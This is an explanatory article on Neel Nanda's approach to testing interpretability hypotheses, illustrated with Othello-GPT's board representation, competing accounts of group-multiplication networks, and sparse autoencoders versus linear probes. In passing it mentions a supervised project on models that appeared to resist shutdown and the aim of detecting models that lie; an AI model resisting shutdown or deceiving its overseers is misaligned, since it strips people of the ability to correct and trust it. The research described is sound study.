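# How Neel Nanda tests an interpretability hunch: the understanding stage of research

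## What the understanding stage is and how it differs from exploration

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network produces its behaviour, using its weights (the numbers set during training) and activations (the numbers it computes each time it processes an input). Most machine learning researchers look only at a model's inputs and outputs. Many interpretability researchers hope that understanding what happens in between will help people detect when a model is lying or diagnose why it fails.

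Neel Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, counts him among the field's founders. According to the MATS profile *Neel Nanda*, he has mentored about fifty alumni through MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. His research includes a study of how a small model represents an Othello board. In December 2025, Nanda reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the DeepMind team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole models and now looked for partial understanding that is useful for safety. A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*.

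Nanda divides a research project into four stages. In ideation the researcher chooses a problem. In exploration the researcher has no definite hypothesis yet and aims to gain information about the problem. In the understanding stage the researcher tests written hypotheses, aiming to become convinced that each is true or false. In distillation the researcher reduces the findings to a few claims and makes them convincing to other people.

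Nanda set this out in his sequence *How I Think About My Research Process*, which he began in April 2025, and again in a longer guide for newcomers, last updated that September. The understanding stage never got its own post. By March 2026 the sequence had four posts. In the third, Nanda linked to a draft of the whole sequence and promised a fourth post on choosing a problem, but the fourth was about writing papers. His account of how to test a hypothesis is scattered across remarks in several places.

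Nanda bases his advice on experience, having supervised more than twenty papers when he wrote the first post. He calls his views subjective, allows that they may not suit other people, and doesn't compare researchers who work this way with researchers who don't. A reader commenting on *How I Think About My Research Process* had copied its principles into the standing instructions of AI coding tools, but admitted to having no real idea yet how much they helped. In the second post, *My Research Process* (2025), Nanda estimates, without having counted, that at least half of papers are basically useless because their authors were not sceptical enough. In the September guide, he is sure that at least one paper he co-authored in the previous year or two is substantially false.

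### When a hunch becomes a hypothesis

"What changes in a language model when developers train it to chat?" is a question for exploration, because it isn't a claim that an experiment could show to be true or false. The understanding stage begins when the researcher knows the problem well enough to write down specific, interesting hypotheses and has some idea of what evidence would show whether they are true.

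A language model reads text in chunks called tokens, and in a chat a special token marks the end of the user's message. Nanda gives the example of asking whether chat models store a summary of the user's prompt in that end-of-turn token. This token has no content of its own, so the model might well use its activations there to hold the gist of the request before it starts to reply.

Two standard techniques, applied here to an invented test, show what decisive evidence could look like. A linear probe is a linear classifier that a researcher trains to read a property from a model's activations. Suppose the researcher feeds the model a few thousand prompts, half about cooking and half about law, and records the activations at each prompt's end-of-turn marker as a list of numbers x. The probe computes w·x + b, a weighted sum of those numbers plus a constant, and classifies the prompt as cooking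 when the total is positive. Training finds the weights w and the constant b that give the fewest mistakes. If the probe then does well on new prompts, information about the topic is present at the marker.

Activation patching can help test whether the model uses that information. The researcher copies activations from one run of the model into another to see which of them change the output. In this case, the researcher would copy the activations at the marker from a cooking prompt into the run on a law prompt. If the reply drifts towards recipes, the activations at the marker matter. If the reply doesn't change, the hypothesis is weakened but not refuted, because the model can still look back at the user's words and may rely on those instead. The researcher would have to block that route, so that everything after the marker can get information about the prompt only from the marker.

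None of this would make sense in exploration, where the aim is looser. An explorer picks the next experiment that is likely to teach the most per unit of time. Nanda suggests making a new plot every few minutes when experiments are quick, and for people on short practice projects he recommends changing approach after two hours without learning anything. In the understanding stage, he has the researcher ask "what am I learning and is it relevant?" Relevance matters now because the researcher has written down hypotheses to test. A striking plot that bears on none of them would be useful in exploration but may be a distraction at this stage.

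Nanda also thinks that believing something false for a while does little harm during exploration, as long as the researcher moves fast and tries by reflex to disprove each new belief. He even warns against too much doubt at that point, because someone who won't follow out the implications of an unproven idea will never find the experiments that could test it. For the same reason, an explorer may spend an afternoon on a single prompt. In the understanding stage, Nanda wants quantitative evidence. If the researcher must rely on reading individual cases, they should be random samples, or at least several examples when there are few to choose from, because it is easy to pick ones that support the hypothesis without meaning to. The exception is when the hypothesis is only that some phenomenon exists, in which case a single trustworthy example is enough.

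Nanda uses the distinction to explain why beginners get stuck. They think they are in the understanding stage when they are still exploring, so they believe they should have a clear hypothesis and an obvious next step, and they feel bad because they have neither. He suggests they drop that expectation. They need a range of ways to look at the problem, such as reading the model's outputs, changing the prompt or training a quick probe, and can then hope that something interesting turns up. He thinks that working out what is going on, and what the plan should be, often takes more than half of a project.

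The opposite mistake is to leave exploration as soon as one plausible idea appears. Nanda's condition for entering the understanding stage does not quite prevent this, since a researcher can often write down a guess made on the first morning, along with a test for it. He also suggests asking, before moving on, whether any anomalies remain unexplained, whether a few more experiments would give a better feel for the problem, and what else could explain the results so far. A researcher who rushes to test the first idea may have no alternative to compare it with.

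In practice, researchers move back and forth between exploration and understanding. While testing a hypothesis, they may find that it was badly posed, that the experiment made no sense, or that a strange result needs exploring before they can interpret it. Exploration can also include tests. Nanda describes making small guesses and checking each with a quick experiment as a good way to explore. The stages are better understood as two attitudes to evidence than as separate periods of time.

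### Whom the evidence has to convince

In his April 2025 outline, Nanda says the goal of the understanding stage is to "convince yourself of a key hypothesis". In the fuller text he asks for evidence both for and against the hypothesis, and in the September guide he writes "true or false". The goal is therefore to test the hypothesis, though the outline's phrase alone could sound like advice to confirm what one already believes. In all these versions, the person to be convinced is the researcher.

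In April, Nanda treated convincing a sceptical outsider as part of distillation. He called this a higher bar because the outsider is harder to persuade and has not seen what the researcher has seen. Someone who has spent two months on a project may be convinced partly by a hundred rough plots and a memory of what went wrong, but a reader needs a few clean experiments.

By September, Nanda also recommends imagining a sceptic during the understanding stage. The researcher pictures an argument with "a really obnoxious skeptic" who keeps finding reasons not to believe the result, and asks what would leave that person with no reasonable objection. Nanda now speaks of a bulletproof case. This advice is in the part of the guide for people moving on to full projects, and he asks rather less of people practising on projects that last a few days.

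The two accounts are compatible, though the later one is stricter. The obnoxious sceptic is imaginary, and is meant to help researchers judge a hypothesis fairly when they want it to be true. Nanda thinks they need this help because being too uncritical feels to them like ordinary research. Real outsiders need readable plots and full technical detail, but these can still wait until the distillation stage.

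### Turning doubts into experiments

Before running the experiment, the researcher sets a five-minute timer and lists the ways the hypothesis could be false. In the end-of-turn marker example, the model might keep the same information at every token, not just at the marker. The information might be there but the model ignores it. The law prompts might be longer than the cooking prompts, so that the probe learns to detect length. Or the code might put the chat into the wrong format. Nanda warns that open models use different chat formats, and that the wrong one may make a model only slightly worse, which is hard to notice but still corrupts the results.

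Alternatively, he suggests writing out the best possible case for the hypothesis and noticing where the argument feels weak. A researcher can spend another five minutes on the observations themselves and what else might have produced them. Novices tend to neglect boring explanations. For example, a researcher may find that one early layer of the model is vital on a certain prompt and build a theory about that prompt, when the same layer is vital on every input. When the hypothesis is that a new method works, the boring explanations include that a simple baseline does just as well or that half the method is unnecessary. Nanda says an untested boring explanation is one of the most common reasons he dismisses other people's papers.

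The researcher then asks for criticism from colleagues or, better, mentors. Language models are easy to consult but sycophantic, so Nanda recommends writing the prompt so that criticism is the polite response, for instance by telling the model that a friend wrote the argument and wants brutal feedback. In September 2025, he wrote that this probably wouldn't work but might help, and that he expected his advice on learning with language models to go out of date fast.

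Each of these worries has to become an experiment. To find good experiments, Nanda imagines the world in which the hypothesis is true and works out what else would have to be true there. Suppose the marker holds a summary, which keeps the gist and loses the details. If the researcher then blocks the model's access to everything before the marker, the model should still be able to output that the user asked about a rental contract, but not the landlord's name. This prediction is much more specific than "the probe will work", and it would be surprising for it to come true if the hypothesis were false.

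It also comes close to Nanda's idea of a great experiment, one that distinguishes conclusively between several plausible hypotheses, confirms a non-trivial prediction of one of them, and is practical. If both the gist and the name survive, the marker holds more than a summary, or the block let some of the prompt through. If neither survives, the marker may hold nothing useful, or the intervention may have broken the model. To help test the rival idea that the marker is nothing special, a researcher can run a control that blocks the prompt in the same way but leaves some ordinary token visible in place of the marker. Nanda admits that researchers rarely reach his ideal. He thinks they learn to design such experiments mainly from experience and from studying the key experiments in papers they admire and asking how someone could have thought of them.

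Quick, simple tests should usually come first. If a hypothesis strongly predicts a result, Nanda looks for the fastest, roughest way to check it, so that he can rule out a wrong idea in an afternoon instead of a month. The test need not involve the model's internals. Careful changes to the prompt can show what causes a behaviour, and simple methods of this kind were enough in a project he supervised on models that appeared to resist shutdown.

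Nanda accepts a shallow check, which could be wrong, for side claims that are unimportant and for claims that were very plausible to begin with, so the researcher can move on to something more interesting. Claims that hold up go into a running document of "things I believe to be true", which lists each hypothesis beside its experiments and their results. Recording which predictions came before the results is also useful.

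### How far a result should move belief

Nanda thinks putting explicit probabilities on everything is generally overkill, but he still uses Bayesian thinking to ask whether an observation was more likely under hypothesis A or hypothesis B. People tend to ask only whether their favourite hypothesis predicted the result, not how well the alternatives predicted it.

Some invented numbers show how much the other half matters. Let A be the hypothesis that the model keeps a summary specially at the end-of-turn marker, and B the hypothesis that it keeps the same information at every token. The researcher starts with even odds. The rule for updating is

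odds after the result = odds before × P(result if A) / P(result if B)

Suppose A and B start at even odds and the probe succeeds, a result with probability 0.9 under A and 0.8 under B. The ratio is 1.125, so the odds become 1.125 to 1. Although the result was likely under A, the probability of A rises only from 50% to about 53%. Now suppose the researcher instead runs the blocking experiment with its control and gets a result with probability 0.9 under A and 0.1 under B. The ratio is 9, so the odds become 9 to 1 and the probability of A rises from 50% to 90%.

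One success of the second kind provides as much evidence as nineteen independent successes of the first. Successes of the first kind wouldn't be independent, though, because if the probe works on cooking and law, it will probably work on sport and medicine too, whichever hypothesis is true. Nanda judges whether two lines of evidence are really different by how well one could have predicted the second result from the first.

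The same arithmetic explains why Nanda distrusts a beginner's failure to refute an idea. Suppose a true hypothesis survives a researcher's checks 95% of the time. If the researcher is bad at finding flaws and false hypotheses survive 70% of the time, survival multiplies the odds that the hypothesis is true by less than 1.4. If only 10% of false hypotheses survive, it multiplies those odds by 9.5. Nanda wants researchers to become good enough at finding flaws in their own ideas that survival is meaningful evidence, and he tells newcomers that they are probably not there yet.

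Nanda also thinks an exciting result is more likely than usual to be wrong, because most true results are not exciting, while a fair number of false ones are. For the same reason, he sets a strict statistical standard. The p-value of a result is the probability of getting one at least that strong if there were no real effect, and many fields accept anything below 0.05. In exploratory work, where there are vastly many possible hypotheses, Nanda would be sceptical of any result whose p-value is not below 0.001. His post on writing papers cites a 2021 finding from psychology by Gordon and colleagues, based on 103 replication attempts, that 74% of findings with p-values of 0.005 or less held up, compared with 28% of those between 0.005 and 0.05.

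These calculations all assume that the true explanation is on the list, and Nanda thinks it often isn't. During exploration, he writes, most of one's probability should normally be on "something I haven't thought of yet". In the example, A and B might start at 20% each, with 60% left for explanations nobody has proposed. The strong result has probability 0.9 under A and 0.1 under B. Nobody can say how likely it is under an unknown explanation, but we can assume 0.5. After that result, A is still nine times as likely as B, but its probability is only 36%, while the unknown explanations still have a combined probability of 60%. A is therefore more likely false than true, even though the experiment strongly favoured it over B.

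More brainstorming and more critics will shrink that 60%, but Nanda concedes that at some point a researcher has to accept the risk of having missed something and move on. His team later proposed a further safeguard in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which recommends limiting the time spent on exploration and then checking the findings against an objective task, starting with the simplest methods. The task has to be one where success would change the researcher's mind about whether they had made progress. One example is predicting which changes to a prompt will stop a model from misbehaving. Someone who can do this reliably has learned something about the model, even if the true explanation was never on the list.

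## A hunch that held up: how a model represents an Othello board

In March 2023, Nanda published *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, an account of a weekend he spent studying a small model that predicts moves in the board game Othello. When he described his four stages of research in 2025, he listed this account as an example of exploration. But it follows his research notes closely enough to show where he moved from exploring to testing.

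### The puzzle

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so the position is hard to work out from a list of moves.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a language model called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data contained only the names of the squares played, with no rules or board, but the model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. Memorised games can't explain this, because a copy trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

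Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify every square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the roughly 27% on an untrained network. Non-linear probes, which were small neural networks, got as few as 1.7% wrong. The researchers also adjusted the model's activations step by step until a non-linear probe's output matched a different board, and the model then predicted moves that were legal on the new board. They concluded that the model represented the board non-linearly.

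Nanda was suspicious of such powerful methods. His best guess was that networks represent features linearly, as directions in the space of activations. A researcher can read such a feature with a weighted sum of the activations and change it by adding a fixed list of numbers to them. He took the successful edits as moderate evidence that Othello-GPT represented the board non-linearly. If it did, he would have had to give up many of his beliefs about models. He later learned that Chris Olah, another interpretability researcher, had predicted an underlying linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote the Othello-GPT paper, had thought it was truly non-linear.

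### From one neuron to a guess

At first Nanda had no idea what a linear board might look like, and no clear next step. He knew nothing about Othello, so he began by playing it against a computer. He then looked at the model's attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and plotted which earlier moves they drew on. Some drew only on every second move. This was the first clue to the answer, but he didn't notice it at the time.

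To narrow things down, he used activation patching. He wanted two games with similar positions, but he couldn't see a principled way to change an early move without disturbing everything after it. So he took the first 30 moves of an arbitrary game and changed only the last one, from H0 to G0 (he counts from zero). This changed C0 from a legal next move to an illegal one. He could then copy activations from the original run into the altered run and see which restored the model's score for C0.

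Nanda patched whole layers and found a few that mattered, then tested single neurons, the individual units within a layer. One of the model's roughly 16,000 neurons, neuron 1393 in layer 5 (L5N1393), restored about 75% of the effect by itself.

To find out what this neuron responds to, he took about 3,000 positions from 50 games and picked out the 30 where it was most active. In some, D1 was white and E2 was black, and in others the colours were reversed. Within a game, the neuron tended to be active on every second move, so he recoded the boards according to whose turn it was. The recoded boards showed that D1 held an opponent's disc and E2 held a disc of the player about to move. If C0 is empty, that player can move there and trap the disc on D1.

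A few other neurons made sense only in this coding. Nanda then wrote in his notes, "Maybe linear probes suck because it's turn based". Li and colleagues had trained their probes to find black and white discs. Perhaps the model instead represented each disc as "mine" or "theirs", relative to the player about to move.

Nanda never fully explained the neuron that gave him the idea. Almost all its strongest activations came from boards with the diagonal pattern, but it was inactive on many other boards that had the pattern. This evidence was enough to suggest a hypothesis, which he could test without working out exactly what the neuron does.

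### What each hypothesis predicts

The earlier failure of linear probes could not decide between the two explanations, because both predict it. To see why the mine-or-theirs hypothesis does, let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The disc's colour is then

c = m × t

where 1 means black and −1 means white. Suppose the model represents both m and t linearly. A linear probe for colour can only compute a weighted sum, a·m + b·t + k, and must make it positive for black discs and negative for white ones. A disc is black when m and t are both 1 or both −1, which requires a + b + k > 0 and −a − b + k > 0. Adding these shows that k must be positive. The two cases in which the disc is white require a − b + k < 0 and −a + b + k < 0, so k must also be negative. No linear probe can satisfy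 all four conditions. A non-linear probe can compute the product, and Nanda guessed that this was what the successful probes had learned to do.

Training a linear probe on only one player's turns can separate the hypotheses because it holds t constant. In the table, the non-linear hypothesis means that the representation is non-linear even within those turns.

| Linear probe for the colour of a disc | If black and white are represented non-linearly | If mine and theirs are represented linearly |
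|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on all turns | Poor | Poor |
| Trained and tested on black's turns | Poor | Nearly perfect |
| Trained on black's turns, tested on white's | Poor | Black and white reversed |
| The same, with the probe's two colours swapped | Poor | Nearly perfect |

The reversal is the most telling prediction. Under the mine-or-theirs hypothesis, the probe should be wrong about nearly every disc on white's turns, while a probe that just failed to carry over to those turns would make scattered mistakes.

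Nanda's instinct was to study more neurons first, but he decided to be bold, partly because he was late for work, and trained the probes straight away. Studying more neurons would mostly have given him more clues of the same kind, whereas the probes could show that he was wrong. Each probe was nearly perfectly accurate on the turns of the player it was trained on. The probe for black's turns also worked fairly well on white's turns once he swapped the colours, though less well in the corners. The two probes found almost exactly opposite directions.

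### Reading the board and editing it

In a fuller study later that year, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes on all turns, labelling each square mine, yours or empty. These probes were up to 99.6% accurate. Linear probes for black, white or empty never got above about 75%, and non-linear ones peaked at 98.7%. Guessing each square's most common state at each point in the game gave 61.8%. The two sets of linear probes used the same model and differed only in how the researchers labelled the discs.

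Even 75% is unimpressive. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, predicted the board from who placed each disc and when, ignoring every flip, and got about 80% of squares right. The black-or-white linear probe gets 74% in Garg's version, so its accuracy is no evidence that the model tracks flips. When squares are labelled mine or theirs instead, the baseline that ignores flips gets 81% and the linear probe gets 99%, which closes 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score.

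As with the end-of-turn marker, an accurate probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. The probe might also calculate part of the answer itself from simpler information. This risk is greater with non-linear probes, since a powerful enough one could read off the list of moves and work out the board from that.

An intervention can show whether the model uses the information the probe detects. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction for a square to the activations, to turn the opponent's disc there into the player's own. They then took the model's top N predictions, where N is the number of legal moves on the edited board, and counted each illegal move included and each legal move left out as an error. Over 1,000 test cases, the model averaged 2.72 errors without the edit and 0.10 with it. More elaborate edits with non-linear probes gave an average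 of 0.12.

These edits are a different line of evidence because they could easily have failed even with a perfect probe. Damaged activations might well make the model predict nonsense, but they are unlikely to make it predict exactly the moves that are legal on a board it was never shown. Li and colleagues had earlier tried edits based on linear black-or-white probes, and the predictions fit the new board worse than with no edit.

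The paper also presents evidence from the attention heads that Nanda had overlooked. Nanda and colleagues found that some heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, which makes sense if the model is computing which discs belong to which player.

### Twenty hours, then the checks

Nanda got his main results in about 20 hours by taking many shortcuts. He had never trained a probe before, so he guessed the training settings. He picked layer 6 because it seemed late enough to be safe, and only later found that the model has already computed the board state by layer 4. He left out the first and last five moves of each game, where the model behaved strangely. Training separate probes for each player's turns also saved him from relabeling the boards.

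He considered the interventions his weakest evidence. The first edit he tried reversed the activations along one square's direction after layer 4, and it worked. Others needed a different layer or a stronger edit, and the newly legal moves usually got lower scores than moves that were already legal. He had only a handful of examples, though he says he did not pick them for being successful. The technical part of his write-up ends with a list of things to clean up, including a better probe and the systematic test of edits that Li and colleagues had used.

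Andrew Lee, who ran all the experiments in the later paper, trained a probe for every layer on whole games and tested the edits on the 1,000 cases. So someone other than Nanda produced the strongest quantitative evidence for the hypothesis, after Nanda had publicly committed to it.

The quick test made sense because a failure would have taken little of Nanda's time and a success would have settled a question he cared about. But testing quickly first was safe only because someone did the checks afterwards. Nanda similarly says that researchers who skimp on rigour need to go back and check. He also warns that he has no idea whether working this fast is good advice, especially for beginners, who have less sense of which steps they can skip. "I think I got pretty lucky," he writes of how fruitful the project was. He doesn't describe the weekends when similar guesses failed, so we can't tell from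 this success how often such guesses succeed.

### Where the board representation falls short

The mine-or-theirs coding also appears in chess-playing language models. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) reports that earlier studies of these models found that linear probes worked for mine and yours but not for white and black. It is less certain how much of Othello-GPT's behaviour the board explains.

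If the model always worked out the board first and then used it to choose moves, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30 this order is sometimes reversed, and more often as the game goes on. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough late in a game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. But editing the model's internal board still worked in the second half of games, cutting average errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the model seems to use the board alongside something else. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) also found that the probability the model gives to illegal moves rises during a game, reaching 7.1% at move 58.

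The directions are not perfectly separate. Julian Baldwin trained a new copy of the model and found that one edit at a single layer could change its predictions almost perfectly. But Baldwin's *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* describes an edit to the corner square A1 that flipped the neighbouring B2 as well, so the model wrongly gave a legal move a low probability. Baldwin could not tell whether the model mixes the two squares together or the probe has learned that their colours tend to go together.

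The linear account may also be incomplete. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) found that they could rebuild the directions for different squares and colours from one set of numbers for the squares, another for the colours, and a rule for combining the two. The 2023 result still stands, since the linear probes work, but the new finding suggests that they capture only part of a more structured representation.

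These results come from the model trained on random games. Li and colleagues also trained a model on championship games, and it tracks the board much less reliably. Vafa and colleagues, cited by Cao and colleagues, found that this second model can accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that leads to the same position. When they replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of the games it produced were invalid.

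## Convincing results that failed later checks: group arithmetic and sparse autoencoders

Nanda's prediction from his guess about Othello came true, and later checks supported the guess. In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, he describes a wrong guess whose predictions also came true. It was about how small networks learn to multiply the elements of a group, and he felt very confident of it before he and his co-authors had their main evidence.

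### Multiplying shuffles with matrices

A group is a set of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the shuffles of a row of cards. Three cards allow six shuffles, counting the one that leaves every card in place. Doing two shuffles in a row always has the same effect as one of the six. The network receives two shuffles, a and b, and must output the shuffle ab, which has the same effect as doing b and then a.

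Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, mainly studied the 120 shuffles of five cards, a group that mathematicians call S5. They proposed that the network uses representation theory, which describes the elements of a group as matrices. With three cards, imagine an equilateral triangle with one place at each corner. Every shuffle is then a rotation or a reflection of the triangle, and a 2×2 matrix ρ describes it. The proposed algorithm has three steps:

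1. Look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them, which gives ρ(ab).
3. For each possible answer c, multiply ρ(ab) by the matrix that undoes c, and score c by the trace of the result (the sum of its diagonal entries).

If c is the right answer, undoing it cancels ab and leaves the identity matrix, whose trace is 2. A wrong answer leaves a reflection, with trace 0, or a rotation by a third of a turn, with trace −1. The right answer therefore always gets the highest score.

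For five cards, the main network seemed to use a family of 4×4 matrices, plus a single number recording whether a shuffle takes an even or odd number of swaps. The traces from these two explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's scores. When Chughtai and colleagues kept only that part of the scores, the network's loss (its measure of error) fell by 70%. The entries of the same matrices accounted for almost everything in the numbers the network stored for each shuffle. Removing the part of the neurons' activity that matched the 4×4 version of ρ(ab) raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing (about 4.8). The researchers then found similar patterns in seven groups and two kinds of network.

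This was a good case by most of Nanda's later standards. He had completed the algorithm, building on Sam Marks's original version, before the key results came in. The evidence came from scores, weights, activations and interventions.

### A different mechanism with the same scores

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) copied the set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. They plotted the values that individual neurons received and noticed that one neuron received only a few distinct values, each corresponding to a coset. In their acknowledgements, they thank Nanda for telling them to "not hold back for fear of offending [him]".

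Shuffles of three cards give an example of a coset. Two of the shuffles leave the first card in place, and they form a subgroup, a smaller group inside the full one. Following each of them with a swap of places 1 and 3 gives a coset, which here contains the two shuffles that move the first card to place 3.

A neuron can help test whether ab is in this coset without multiplying any matrices. It compares the place where b sends the first card with the place from which a fills place 3, by subtracting one place number from the other. If b sends the first card to place 2, and a moves whatever is in place 2 to place 3, the neuron gets 2 − 2 = 0, which means the card ends up in place 3. Any other result means it ends up elsewhere. These neurons output zero when the result is negative, so a second neuron with the signs reversed catches those cases. When either neuron is active, the network lowers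 its scores for answers that put the first card in place 3. With three cards, nine such tests, one for each card and place, rule out every answer except the right one, and with five cards it takes 25.

The two mechanisms are hard to tell apart because they produce the same pattern of scores. Suppose the network scores each answer by how many cards that answer puts in the same place as the right answer does.

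| Possible answer (three cards) | How many there are | Score from the trace | Cards in the right place |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong by one swap | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong for all three cards | 2 | −1 | 0 |

The number of cards in the right place is always the trace plus one, and the same holds for five cards and the 4×4 matrices. Scores that follow the traces are therefore equally good evidence for both mechanisms. The removal experiments don't distinguish the two mechanisms either, because the weights that match the matrices also carry out the coset tests.

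Stander and colleagues looked for evidence that only one mechanism would explain. In 228 networks trained on shuffles of five or six cards, more than 99.2% of neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than they did overall, and most of these hardly varied within the cosets. The matrix algorithm gives no reason to expect this. Neurons that tested for the same coset also had similar output weights, with an average correlation of 0.81. Neurons for different but related subgroups often shared a representation, yet their average correlation was about zero. Apart from the even-or-odd part, the researchers found no sign of matrix multiplication.

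They also tested the coset mechanism with interventions. The mechanism depends on whether a neuron's total is zero, so the network should do better if its neurons output the size of the total and ignore its sign. When the researchers made this change, the loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. They wrote that the matrix algorithm did not predict this improvement, and that they became confident in their own account only after the interventions.

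### Testing the replacement

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated these interventions on networks that add numbers modulo 53, as on a clock with 53 hours. Because 53 is prime, the group's only subgroups are itself and the one containing only zero, so the coset mechanism can't work there. Every intervention still changed performance in the same direction as before. For example, ignoring the sign of the neurons' totals cut the loss from 0.0711 to 0.0045.

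A neuron that outputs x when x is positive and zero otherwise computes (x + |x|)/2. In these networks the x/2 parts roughly cancel when summed across neurons, so replacing the output with |x| is much like doubling it, which makes an already accurate network more confident. The intervention results were therefore compatible with cosets but weren't strong evidence for them. Stander and colleagues had made much the same criticism of the earlier paper.

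A possible reply comes from *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), which argues that networks learning modular addition use approximate cosets, even where exact ones don't exist. If so, the networks in the control may have used a mechanism related to the coset one after all. But the interventions still couldn't distinguish exact cosets from approximate ones.

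Wu and colleagues also found that both earlier papers had described the neurons correctly. Every S5 network they examined had neurons that used a single representation and were nearly constant on cosets. The triangle shows how both descriptions can be true. If it is drawn with place 2 at the top and places 1 and 3 at the bottom left and right, the horizontal positions of places 1, 2 and 3 are −1, 0 and 1. The neuron described above can use these numbers instead of 1, 2 and 3, because only the difference matters. Each number it compares depends only on where one card goes, so that number is constant on cosets. The same number is the horizontal position of one corner after a matrix has moved it, so it is also a weighted sum of that matrix's entries. The neuron uses the position of a corner and does not require the product of two matrices.

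This account also explained a puzzle from the 2023 paper. S5 has two important families of 4×4 matrices, and the networks learned one much more often than the other. Chughtai and colleagues had expected matrix size to determine which ones a network learned, but reported that it didn't. Wu and colleagues point out that the more common family can work by moving five vectors around, which takes 25 neurons, while the other needs ten vectors and 100 neurons. The networks' unexplained preference was an anomaly, and Nanda now advises researchers to ask whether any anomalies remain before they settle on a hypothesis.

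For a stricter test, Wu and colleagues turned each explanation into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks, in about a third of the time needed to check every input. The coset explanation gave no guarantee for any of them. They concede that this is only weak evidence against cosets, because their program may have been too pessimistic a translation of the idea. They also say they understand only about half of their networks. In many of the failures, the network really did depart from their explanation.

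More recent work supports the part of Nanda's guess about representations. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved for a similar type of network that each neuron almost always settles on a single representation (and its mirror image, where that differs). The neuron keeps only the simplest, rank-one part of the matrices. In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) used representation theory to calculate, before training, which 16 dimensions an S5 network's stored numbers would end up in. An ordinary network took a median of 64,050 training steps to reach 95% accuracy on new pairs, while one confined to those dimensions from the start took 150.

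### Why the usual precautions did not help

Nanda wants researchers to record which results they predicted and which they interpreted afterwards. Post-hoc interpretation is weaker evidence because people can usually find some story to fit results they have already seen. But Nanda had his group arithmetic algorithm in advance, and recording that would have made the evidence for it look stronger than it was, because the coset mechanism led to the same results.

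Jeong and colleagues show how to get more from advance predictions. They expected networks that started closer to the right 16 dimensions to learn sooner. Before seeing any data, they wrote down five formulas for how much sooner and committed to whichever fitted best. They fitted the formulas to networks they had moved closer, then used them to predict when ordinary networks would learn. The best-fitting formula, which they had expected to win, predicted a median of 63,158 steps and was off by 1.4%. The other four were off by at least 29%. As a control, they also moved networks towards a random set of dimensions, and found that the effect was specific to the right ones.

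Another of Nanda's precautions is to re-implement key experiments from scratch or get the same evidence in a somewhat different way. He thinks researchers should verify at least 75% of the experiments worth mentioning in a paper. If an AI tool wrote most of the code for a key experiment, he recommends rewriting it by hand. Rewriting protects against bugs, but a bug wasn't the problem here. Stander and colleagues rebuilt the experiment and soon saw the same concentration on representations. They found the cosets only because they also looked at the raw values of single neurons, whereas the earlier paper had mostly measured how well the network matched the matrices.

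### Sparse autoencoders against simpler tools

The group papers disagreed about what a network does. A claim that a method is useful can fail even when the method works, because something simpler may work better. This happened to Nanda's team with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which it spent most of 2024 studying.

An SAE is a network trained to rewrite a model's activations x as a combination of a few features:

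x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is the fixed direction for one feature, and the matching f measures how strongly that feature is present. There may be many thousands of features, but training pushes nearly all the f values to zero on any one input. Researchers look at the texts that activate a feature and guess what it stands for. They don't have to choose the concepts in advance, so they hoped the SAE would produce a readable list of the concepts the model uses.

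In the first half of 2024, the team tried to improve scores such as how accurately an SAE could rebuild the activations. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says he doesn't think he learned much in those months. The team then began asking what SAEs could be used for. When the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, SAEs performed worse than linear probes and steering vectors. A steering vector is typically the difference between a model's average activations on two sets of prompts, such as happy and sad ones. Researchers add it to the activations to change the model's behaviour.

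A likely reason is that a probe learns from labelled examples of exactly the concept the researcher cares about, while an SAE may have split that concept across several features or missed it. Suppose an SAE feature picks out prompts about law with 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The method clearly works, but if a probe gets 97%, someone who needs to find those prompts has no reason to use the SAE. In his post on writing papers, Nanda likewise distinguishes between showing that a method "works at all" and showing that it is worth using. He thinks interpretability researchers are especially likely to confuse the two because the field relies so much on qualitative evidence.

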